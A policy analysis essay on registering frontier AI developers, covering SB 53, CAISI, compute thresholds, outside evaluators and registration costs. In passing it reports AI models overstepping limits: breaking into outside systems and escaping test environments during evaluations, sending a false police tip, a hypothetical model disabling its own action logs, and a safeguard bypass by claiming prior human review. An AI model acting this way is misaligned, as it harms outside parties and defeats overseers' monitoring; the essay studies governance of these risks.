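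Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. He later became more critical and told Mission Local that SB 1047, his earlier bill, would have covered the incident. That bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI argues that the state could by now have had mandatory audits and stronger measures against loss of control. It is hard to know whether they would have prevented this attack, because a yearly audit could easily have missed a message board that appeared in May and led to a break-in by July. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats changed.

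Newsom started that process on September 18 with the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave the Government Operations Agency until November 16 to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. The changes were to include a new definition of critical safety incidents that would cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents" like those developers had recently disclosed. This definition could be much broader than OpenAI's, because a company can lose control of a model without affecting anyone outside the company. The order also called for recommendations on independent checks of developers' filings, outside evaluators inside their laboratories, and a "kill switch" for frontier models. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026) notes that some of these ideas came from the bill Newsom had vetoed.

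The recommendations came out in November, and Gillian Hadfield was one of four experts who advised on them. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they include wider incident reporting, tested plans for shutting models down, and letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Despite Hadfield's involvement, the headline proposals do not include a register of developers or models. Newsom had recently signed a law creating a state register of AI auditors, but unless the legislature goes further, California will have no register of the companies that build frontier models.

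If the state gained the power to order a shutdown, an official using it in the middle of the night would need to know whom to call and where every copy of the model was running. The official couldn't rely on wider incident reporting for this, because they might have to act before the first report arrived.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

Both the register and the incident report depend on the developer knowing what its models are doing. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to government agencies. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The tip ended up in spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* and The Business Times,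 Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

Registration would have added nothing here. The police had no reason to suspect that an AI model had written the tip, so they had no reason to look up its developer. Anthropic knew whom to tell as soon as it discovered what had happened. It had already been selling Haiku 4.5 for months, so officials didn't need a filing to learn that the model existed.

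A strict reporting deadline would not have helped much either, since a 72-hour clock starts only when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI's proposed definition would not clearly cover the case, because sending a message through a public form doesn't require bypassing any security. The police could have heard sooner only if Anthropic had monitored its agents' internet activity more closely. Anthropic judged the impact of the incidents minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

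## Building expertise inside government

A report is useful only if the official reading it knows enough to ask the right questions, and governments have often lacked such officials. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* argues that a small team of informed analysts could have foreseen AI's rapidly growing demand for energy years in advance, but that the federal government lacked the staff and technical capacity. Supporters of registration expect it to help reduce this shortage, because the people running a register would spend their time reading about frontier models and questioning the companies that build them.

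### From a filing to advice

Hadfield wants the register to have staff who can learn from the filings as well as store them. Suppose five developers file the results of their safety tests, and one reports that its new model can switch off the software that logs its actions. The staff notice that the other four did not test for this and ask them to do so. Two find the same ability in their own models. The staff then have reason to think that the ability comes from training methods several companies share, and they can warn the government's cybersecurity agency not to rely on such logs. No company could have worked this out alone, because none sees the others' results.

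Hadfield expects the knowledge to spread from there. The register's staff could alert lawmakers and other departments to risks, and help those departments build up experts of their own. A bank regulator worried about AI agents making payments, for example, could consult the register's staff. Hadfield calls the register a "seed crystal" for any new agencies that the evidence shows a country needs, but does not expect all later regulation to go through it.

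Officials can compare filings only if developers answer the same questions in the same way. California lets developers decide what to include in their internal-use summaries, so one company could send two pages on cyberattacks and another forty on biological weapons. An official could read both and still not know which model was more dangerous.

Secrecy also limits how far the knowledge can spread. Before passing incident reports to other parts of government, California's officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety and security, according to the statute on Counsel Stack. They have no similar permission to share the internal-use summaries, so the state health official best able to judge a company's assessment of biological risks might never see it.

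### Measuring AI without asking the companies

An older proposal, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021), would build expertise without any filings. Governments would measure AI systems themselves, often enough to see trends. Officials would test products on the market, follow scores on standard benchmarks, and count research papers to see which fields were growing. Governments could pay outsiders for some of the work but would set the goals and keep the core data and tools. Doing the work in-house would train a group of skilled public servants, who could then advise other departments.

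A good example is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems in 2019. It found that many performed differently across demographic groups, and published 1,200 additional pages of technical analysis. An earlier NIST dataset and method had also helped academics investigate the same problem. NIST gained this expertise by running tests, without needing a register of developers.

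In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark rule out privileged access to companies' internal information, so officials would learn only what an ordinary customer could. That limit was more reasonable in 2021 than it is now. They suggested, for example, that officials estimate training compute by reading research papers, but by 2025 compute was among the topics on which developers disclosed least. In a later paper, Whittlestone and Mulani ask companies for this kind of internal information. Registration would restore some of the data that the 2021 plan assumed would be public.

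Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that, without such investment, AI would keep surprising policymakers, who would respond with hurried and badly informed laws. The Institute for Progress (IFP) describes a similar reaction to the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both of which were much better at cyberattacks than earlier models. The White House hastily set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. Weeks later, the agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos. According to IFP, the government had had more than a year's warning of such abilities. One more filing would probably have made little difference, because the government lacked people whose job was to act on the warnings it already had.

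### Evidence first, rules later

Governments may also have reason to collect filings before anybody knows what rules they will lead to. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a legislature may entrench rules that do not work if it acts early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if it waits for better evidence. A law that makes companies disclose what they know, and lets officials check it, should produce the evidence for better rules later.

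A legislature that makes every developer run a particular safety test may choose one that measures the wrong thing, and companies could then spend years passing it before anyone repeals the requirement. Requiring developers to report whatever tests they already run would burden them much less, and the reports might show which test is worth requiring. Supporters of SB 53 needed an argument like this because, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, critics had said there was too little evidence to justify regulation. The law's findings, reproduced by AGORA, refer to building an "evidence environment".

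The argument depends on lawmakers getting the evidence before harm occurs, and on the reports containing what they need to know. So far SB 53 has done poorly on both. The filings are confidential and the first public account of incidents is not due until 2027, so the filings have given lawmakers outside California almost nothing to learn from.

Other states copied the law anyway. Singer and colleagues say SB 53 inspired the laws in Illinois and New York, whose governor signed before SB 53 took effect. Neither state could have known from the filings whether California's approach worked. SB 53 was intended to produce evidence for later rules, but it became a model for them before the public had seen any of that evidence.

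It is unclear whether California's November recommendations relied on companies' filings under SB 53. In announcing them, the Governor cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The best-known incidents came to light through companies' public statements, not SB 53 reports. However, the agency that wrote the recommendations consulted the Office of Emergency Services, so confidential reports may have influenced them.

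The state did learn from SB 53, mostly that the law's definition of an incident was too narrow. Without it, the legislature might have made the same mistake later, in a law that imposed heavier duties. This is an argument for starting with disclosure, though a weaker one than Singer and colleagues make.

The November recommendations also go well beyond gathering evidence. They would have the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during both training and deployment. They would also let it cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. They came less than eleven months after SB 53 took effect. The state had decided either that it knew enough to act or that waiting to learn more was too risky.

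### Whether reading filings builds skill

A register might not give its staff enough to read. If an official spent three days on each filing, the 15 or so new models a year above 10^26 FLOP would take only 45 working days. Even the 57 models a year expected by the end of the decade would take 171 days, less than one full-time job. One official could therefore read every filing carefully, but nobody will become an expert from two months of reading a year.

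Testers get more practice than officials who only read filings, and they find out when they are wrong. IFP describes evaluators reading through hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to check whether it solved a problem properly, found the answer by trying everything, or failed because the question was faulty. Someone who has done this will be quicker to doubt an impressive score in a filing than an official who sees only the score. Officials could learn more from the filings by writing down what they expect a model to do and comparing that with later test results, but they would need somebody to run the tests.

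A recent chemistry test shows what officials can learn this way. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions on chemistry that could serve good or bad purposes. The company Scale AI built it with CAISI, the American testing centre since renamed CAISSI, and tried it on about 30 frontier models. The models typically got half the answers right, and the best got about two-thirds. Models often recognised that a question might have a harmful use and answered it anyway. This surprised Scale's research lead, and officials would be unlikely to learn it from a filing unless a developer had thought to test for it.

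The other quick way to get expertise is to hire people who already have it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI. Britain's AISI has built its reputation on testing. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with their leading models in 2026 list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

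Hadfield answers that the government lacks inside knowledge more than it lacks experts. An outside tester can't see, for example, how a company trained its model or how often users ask for dangerous things. Former employees can bring some of that knowledge, but only about one company, and it will soon be out of date. Testers could use filings to decide what to look for, and officials could check the filings against the test results. If a government could afford only testing or filings, it would probably learn more from testing, as long as companies gave testers access.

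### Money, staff and turnover

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for 2026, out of $55 million for NIST's work on AI, according to a letter from House members published by Americans for Responsible Innovation. A temporary loan brings CAISI's funding to about $15 million. IFP estimates that each technical specialist costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. The table shows how many specialists CAISI could employ at that cost if it spent nothing on other needs, such as the computing power that tests require.

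| Annual funding | Basis | Specialists at $350,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Money from Congress for 2026 | 29 |
| $15 million | The same, plus the temporary loan | 43 |
| $20 million | AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill | 57 |
| $27 million | The president's request for 2027 | 77 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate of what CAISI needs | 240 |

The British institute, AISI, is already near the bottom row. Transformer reported in July that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding, while ABC News put the ratio at about eight in November. The two figures are consistent if Transformer counted the loan and ABC News did not, and both imply an AISI budget of $80 million to $90 million a year. AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

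IFP's estimate assumes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, but IFP thinks senior researchers would need more. Few people in Washington seem to oppose giving CAISI extra money. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

A bigger budget would not fix the turnover in CAISI's leadership. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to that company. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has also run the centre since then. Experienced researchers may hesitate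 to take a job they could lose within a week because of their previous employer.

CAISI's experts have also struggled to influence decisions. CAISI had apparently tested one of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only days before the Commerce Department blocked both, but according to Transformer its findings had little effect on the decision. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The move might give them more influence, but critics told ABC News that it might also lead the White House to alter or suppress findings that the industry disliked, and outsiders would find this hard to detect. CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in June, and that month Senator Budd's office (2026)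 released a letter asking the White House about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop.

California sends filings to an agency with far more people but much broader responsibilities. Its Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has 1,914 positions and a budget of $3 billion, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), but $2.4 billion of the budget goes mainly to grants and disaster funding. These totals don't show how many people read reports from AI developers. The duty to send risk summaries appears on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, which suggests that cybersecurity staff handle them. Those staff would be well placed to understand a break-in by AI agents, but perhaps not an assessment of biological weapons.

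The office's record with another complicated technology is not encouraging. In 2018 it expected to finish a new digital system for emergency calls by 2022, at a five-year cost of $132 million. The state has since spent $457 million, mostly on running costs, and the office now expects to finish in 2030. The legislature's analysts complained that the office had not explained what the problems were or what alternatives it had considered. Reading AI reports is a different job, but it also requires officials to judge technical explanations from private companies.

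New York has a better design on paper. Its new AI office will assess large frontier developers and publish annual reports, according to Government Technology. The developers must contribute to its running costs, which could protect it if legislators lose interest. At IFP's figure of $350,000 each, ten specialists would cost $3.5 million a year. If five companies shared the bill equally, each would pay $700,000, or about 0.14 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers. New York should therefore be able to afford good people, but we won't know whether it has hired them until the office starts work.

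The EU's AI Office may have the best chance to learn from filings because it can follow up with formal questions. If several companies answer the questions it sent in August, its staff can begin making the comparisons Hadfield describes.

### Dependence on the companies

An official who does not understand a filing will usually ask the developer to explain it. That is sensible, but an official who learned only from developers would know their account of their models and have little idea where it was wrong. SB 53 offers few other sources. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and that it leaves the state to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois will gain another source when its annual audits begin in 2028.

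Governments can come to depend on companies for tests too. CAISI chose the subject of DualChem, but Scale had the expertise in writing good tests, and it has offered to build more in any field the government wants. Scale also sells testing services to private companies. Whittlestone and Clark warned that if governments did not learn to measure AI themselves, industry would pay for measurements that suited its commercial interests. The partnership does not prove that this has happened, and CAISI could not have built everything alone on $10 million a year. But its staff will learn less from running a test than from designing one, and they may find it harder to notice what the questions leave out.

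Government, industry and think tanks also recruit from the same small group of people. Michael Chen, who worked on the Carnegie report, has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also worked on it and who proposed the national register with Hadfield in 2023, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, one of the report's advisers, has gone to OpenAI. None of these moves is improper, and California has gained someone who knows its law well. But a government that trains an official to question AI companies may soon lose that person to one of them, and an official who hopes for such a job has a reason to ask easier questions.

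A register keeps some knowledge in government when staff leave. The filings remain, and so do the officials' questions and the companies' answers if somebody wrote them down. A new director of CAISI could use these records to see what each company had said about its earlier models and which of those statements later tests had contradicted.

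## Gaps, costs and other sources of the same knowledge

A registry is useful only if it covers the right models and its records are accurate. Officials can miss a model because no law requires anyone to register it, or because a company's filing is incomplete.

### Models that nobody has to register

A compute threshold leaves out small models, some of which are very capable. When OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, it could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think it almost certainly fell below 10^26 FLOP. They can't be sure, because their evidence is a Microsoft research paper that put the model at about 100 billion parameters, a figure Microsoft may have published by accident. A company can also run hundreds of small models as a team, which isn't necessarily safer than one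 large model just because each member took less compute to train.

Companies near the threshold can argue about what counts towards it. When governments first set compute thresholds, most people assumed that pre-training used about 99 per cent of the compute. By 2025 observers estimated that post-training used 10 to 20 per cent. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 FLOP and a company uses 8×10^25 for pre-training and 1.5×10^25 for post-training. The total is 9.5×10^25, so the company doesn't have to file. But if it also used 10^25 FLOP to have an older model write practice problems for the new one, and the law counts that, the total is 1.05×10^26 and the company has to file.

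Ball and Ramakrishnan list other questions of this kind. If a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier save, does the repeated work count twice? If a model keeps learning after release, does all the computing its customers use count as training? Lawmakers could answer these questions, but two states might answer them differently, leaving a model on one state's register but not the other's. Companies would favour whichever answer kept them below the threshold, and officials might have to audit their training to check whether they were right.

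Foreign developers are harder to reach. A Chinese company that doesn't sell in Europe or operate in New York doesn't have to file with either government. Officials can test any model whose weights the company publishes, but not one it keeps to itself. No filing could list everyone who had downloaded a published model. Someone who removes the model's safeguards with a little further training also uses far too little computing to reach any registration threshold.

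A company can also have a powerful model that it never releases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers a model known only as "Model 2". In mid-July Anthropic was using it internally and considered it slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Neither New York's register nor the one that McKernon and colleagues designed would have included it. Outsiders know about it because Anthropic published the report.

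### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose applying the law to large developers, whatever models they build. They leave open how strict the rules should be, but covered companies would at least have to disclose their riskiest activities. Their sample wording applies to anyone who spent more than an illustrative $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. Dean Ball joined the White House science office after co-writing the paper.

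Part of the case for regulating companies rather than individual models is practical. Training methods change every few months, but the list of companies at the frontier changes slowly, and Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten in the United States. Legislators with no technical background can also understand a company's spending more easily than its training methods. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking, where a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. It makes more sense to regulate drugs one at a time, because a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous through something its maker does later.

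They also argue that some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might guard a training secret so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might have a powerful agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a much weaker model that knows about them, and the two could be dangerous together. An official who saw a separate filing for each model could easily miss these dangers.

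A law that covers companies also doesn't have to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain, combine and repackage their models, and a law based on models has to specify which of these changes require another filing. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have a company report at regular intervals whether it had found major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or deploying. Between those reports, it would disclose any big decision likely to make its systems much more capable. This reporting would cover Model 2, as well as improvements from better scaffolding, which don't appear in training notices.

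A company could try to avoid registration by dividing its research among several subsidiaries that each spent $900 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already look through such arrangements in banking, bankruptcy and employment law, and that the trick would be obvious in an industry with so few companies. They admit they have no very good answer to the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to developers too small for the law to cover, and suggest spending heavily on making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

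Lawmakers could deal with part of that problem by using both tests for registration. A spending test would cover large developers, and a low compute threshold, such as the 10^23 FLOP that McKernon and colleagues suggest, would cover small companies training models on biological data.

This seems a better way to decide who must file than a compute threshold alone, though the law must also require companies to report useful information. New York already registers companies, but officials will learn very little about AI from their filings.

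### Filings that are wrong or incomplete

A company can accidentally leave something important out of a report. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material to share with METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

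Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, Claude reviewed them, and the company found nothing else as serious. An honest report to an official on July 30 would have covered only three of the four incidents and given the official no reason to suspect another. Anthropic found the fourth incident because an outside organisation was about to look at the evidence.

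Other omissions are easier to see. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 at least three times that year. SB 53 lets large developers write their own safety frameworks but requires them to follow them. In its framework, published in May, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, OpenAI would assign the model to one of three tiers, which determine the precautions the company must take.

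The Midas Project found no tiers in the documents published with GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and gave Astra the highest rating for cyberattacks. But the Midas Project says the older policy doesn't assess loss of control, the danger that OpenAI's agents had demonstrated at Hugging Face two months before Astra came out.

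OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer *Frontier Governance Framework* explained how its practices matched specific legal requirements. OpenAI's website similarly describes the newer framework as a public document focused on regulatory obligations. This might be a good defence if the newer framework only described what the company was already doing, but it is weaker if that framework promised a tier for every model. Its section on risk tiers has a heading for each of the four categories, including loss of control. OpenAI may also have assigned tiers without publishing them.

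The Midas Project could make this accusation only because the framework and the reports on the models were both public. If OpenAI had filed them confidentially with a register, an official would have had to notice the missing tiers. A form with a box for each tier would make that easy, because a missing tier would leave an empty box. Even so, with confidential filing, governments lose some help from critics who read company documents closely.

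Companies also have reasons to publish less than they know. METR compared the internal and public versions of Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed in their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

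This is good evidence that a government relying on public documents could overestimate a company's safeguards. It's less clear that a full confidential filing would be enough. Jurkovic and colleagues saw only what Anthropic had written about itself, so they could criticise its reasoning but could not check whether it had left anything out. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, though it did neither.

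METR got much more access for its next study but could publish less of what it saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed it to protect confidential information that might help other developers move faster. METR could still give its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing.

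One of those conclusions matters a good deal to governments. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders have to take this on trust. Officials with a legal right to the missing evidence could judge for themselves without revealing it to rivals. They would need good technical staff, though, because METR says much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

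### What governments can learn in other ways

Governments have other ways to learn about frontier models, and some produce better information than a registration filing would. The table compares them with a filing that states who is training a model, how much computing it uses and how it did in tests.

| Source | What officials can learn | Who can end it | Replaces or checks a filing? |
|---|---|---|---|
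| Voluntary testing agreements | What a particular model can do | The company or the government | Checks the test results |
| US voluntary framework of June 2026 | What a model can do shortly before release | The company or the White House | Checks the test results; partly replaces notice of a release |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Whether a company's safety controls work, if it shares its audits | The company | Neither, unless officials see the audits |
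| Cloud providers' records | Who is using large numbers of chips, where and when | The provider, unless a law requires the records | Checks computing, location and dates |
| Intelligence work | What foreign developers are doing | The government; better security can also defeat it | Replaces a filing where nobody has to file |
| Whistleblowers | What a company has hidden or got wrong | The employee; an employer can also discourage it | Checks any part of a filing |
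| Public estimates | Data centres, chips and rough training compute | Companies can stop publishing, but can't hide buildings | Checks computing; partly replaces a list of developers |

Testing produces the most direct evidence of what a model can do. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), companies that have agreements with CAISI, the American testing centre, sometimes supply versions of their models with weaker safeguards so that testers can look for national security risks. In earlier work with Anthropic, CAISI found that a user could get past a model's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request. Anthropic then fixed the flaw, which it presumably could not have reported in a filing because it hadn't known about it. But CAISI has no permanent legal standing, and Meta was not among the five companies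 that had signed agreements by May 2026.

Private evaluators can sometimes see even more. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

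Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* because METR has too few people, some of them have close social ties to AI company employees, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. The last problem is the most serious, since a bank can't dismiss a supervisor who finds something embarrassing. But METR's reviews have contained real criticism, and its request for transcripts led to the discovery of the fourth incident. Evaluators who depend on a company's consent can still catch its mistakes, but they are a poor safeguard if the company has decided to hide something.

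The American voluntary framework is hard to judge from outside because the White House decided not to publish it, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #79*. It resulted from President Trump's executive order of June 2026, which called for companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release and said that it did not create a licensing requirement. Officials may be learning a great deal from the framework, but Congress and the public can't read what companies have been asked to do. If the framework follows the order, it also depends on a release date, so it would not help with a model like Model 2 that a company kept for itself.

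The White House accord of September 29, which is public, asks companies that train frontier models to monitor the models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee it all. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and OpenAI's president signed the two-page document. The auditors report to the company's board, not to the government. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding and the text says it may one day make sense to turn it into law. If companies follow it, they will at least have audits that a government could later ask to see.

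Officials could check a company's reported training compute against the chip owner's records. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that the largest data centres should send auditors detailed but anonymised reports on how their chips are used. In one version, an auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

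Suppose a company reports a training run of 5×10^25 FLOP, but its cloud provider's records show that it kept 100,000 chips busy for 60 days. At 4×10^14 useful operations per second per chip, that is about 2×10^26 FLOP, four times the reported figure. The company might have used the rest for experiments or serving customers, but officials would know to ask about the difference. This check works less well for companies such as Google that own their data centres, because the same company files the report and keeps the records. Records of large jobs by foreign customers would also be useful, since a foreign developer renting American chips may have no duty to file anywhere.

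A government may have to rely on intelligence agencies to learn about foreign developers that use their own chips. These agencies can look for unannounced models without the developer's consent. But American agencies face strict legal limits on spying on American companies, which build most frontier models, and their intelligence on foreign models is often too secret to share with the civilian officials who test models or write rules.

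Whistleblowers can reveal what a company knows and has chosen not to report. SB 53 protects employees who work on safety if they report a serious danger to the authorities. But governments can't count on whistleblowers, because they come forward only when they feel strongly enough and may know only one part of the company. A register would make them more useful, because an employee who knows a filing is false could point to a specific statement the company was legally required to get right, instead of complaining that the company is generally careless.

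Public estimates are cheap and independent, and Epoch AI's work on data centres and chips can show which companies could train a frontier model. Estimates for individual models, such as the one for o1-mini, are much less certain. An official could use Epoch AI's numbers to spot a filing that was wrong by a factor of ten, but probably not one wrong by half.

### What a legal duty adds

Most of these sources depend on the goodwill of the companies or the interest of whoever is in power. That may be enough while both sides want to cooperate. When Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly decided not to submit new models to Britain's AI Security Institute in September, the institute could not require them to. A legal duty also applies to companies that would prefer not to answer, which are often the ones officials most want to hear from.

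Mandatory registration also removes a disadvantage of being candid. A developer that volunteers details of a worrying test may look more dangerous than a rival that ran the same test and kept quiet. If every developer must answer the same question, officials can compare the answers and treat a missing one as suspicious. Under a voluntary scheme, a company might not answer simply because it was busy or disliked the form.

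Companies can reply that they already share more in voluntary tests than any law is likely to require, and that they might become less open if lawyers had to approve every sentence. This is a real risk, because engineers talk more freely to testers they trust than to an agency that can fine their employer. But a government could require a short filing of basic facts and test results by law, and continue to arrange deeper tests by agreement. It would then still receive the filing if the agreement broke down.

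The duty to register should be in a statute. President Biden's reporting requirement was also legally binding, but it rested on an executive order, which his successor revoked on his first day in office.

### What registration costs

The direct cost to large companies is small. A developer that employed five specialists solely to prepare filings, at the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 each, would spend $1.75 million a year. That is less than 0.2 per cent of $1 billion, the annual spending that would bring a company under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law. Belfield also expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what frontier developers spend.

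The staff time required may matter more, because the people best able to describe a model's dangers are often the people trying to reduce them. Companies may also have to report to California, New York, Illinois and the EU, each with its own form and definitions. A single federal filing would reduce the repetition, but its sponsors might have to give up state laws to get it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubts that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

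Theft is a more serious concern. A spy who broke into a detailed register could read about every leading developer's training methods, security and weaknesses in one place. Government agencies can't rule out such a break-in. In 2024 CISA told chemical sites that an intruder had got into the online system they used to file their Top-Screens and security plans, although it found no evidence that the intruder had taken data.

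Supporters can reply that the companies hold the same secrets and don't guard them very well either. RAND has defined five levels of security for AI developers, and according to Belfield, no company in 2024 had reached the third, which is enough to stop most criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A thief who wanted one company's training method would probably attack that company, but only the register would let a thief compare all the companies' secrets. The best protection is to collect less. A list of names, contacts, training compute and dates would be of little use to a thief, and officials could read the most sensitive test results at the company's offices without keeping a copy.

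A government might also misuse the register against a company it disliked. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lower its safeguards on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian", according to SecureWorld. In such a dispute, officials could search the company's filings for small errors to punish, or leak an alarming test result. Because the filings would be confidential, outsiders might not notice if the government treated one company more harshly than its rivals.

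The Pentagon did this without a register, as supporters would point out, but that doesn't show that a register would be harmless. Congress could reduce the danger by giving the register to an agency whose head the president can't easily dismiss, limiting how officials may use filings, and having an inspector general check that officials treat companies alike. Congress would be wise to adopt these safeguards at the start, because a government already misusing the register is unlikely to propose limits on itself.

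American companies could also challenge the duty in court, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make them speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated it by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court objected to a duty to write reports on how online services might harm children. California argued that those reports would be confidential, but this did not change the outcome.

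In both cases, companies had to give views on contested subjects. Training compute and the address of a data centre are facts, and governments have long required businesses to report facts. An assessment of whether a model could cause a catastrophe is closer to the reports that the court rejected. So officials may learn least from the filings that are easiest to defend in court. To get around this, they could ask a company which tests it ran and what the results were, without asking what it thinks the results mean.

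In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that the government could owe a pesticide maker compensation for disclosing trade secrets that the company had submitted under a promise of secrecy. US officials can still demand confidential information from AI companies, but the government may have to pay if it promises to protect that information and then publishes it.

### From notice to approval

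Critics of registration often fear what might follow it more than the filing, and some supporters of stricter rules have openly described the later steps. Belfield starts with companies notifying the government about planned frontier training runs. As AI became more capable and the risks grew, regulators could require an assessment before each run. The company might have to make a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, as nuclear plant operators do. In time, this could become "preapproval", like the permission governments require for some dangerous biological experiments and for rocket launches. Belfield says a run should not go ahead if regulators were not satisfied that its risks were low enough. He also suggests that governments might allow only companies that accept this oversight to build up large numbers of advanced chips.

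McKernon and colleagues deny that their register is a first step toward licensing, but critics can reasonably answer that later politicians won't be bound by their intentions. A register would make licensing easier to introduce, because the government would already have a list of developers, a legal definition of who is covered, and staff used to reading the filings. A legislature might only need to add a sentence allowing officials to refuse a filing.

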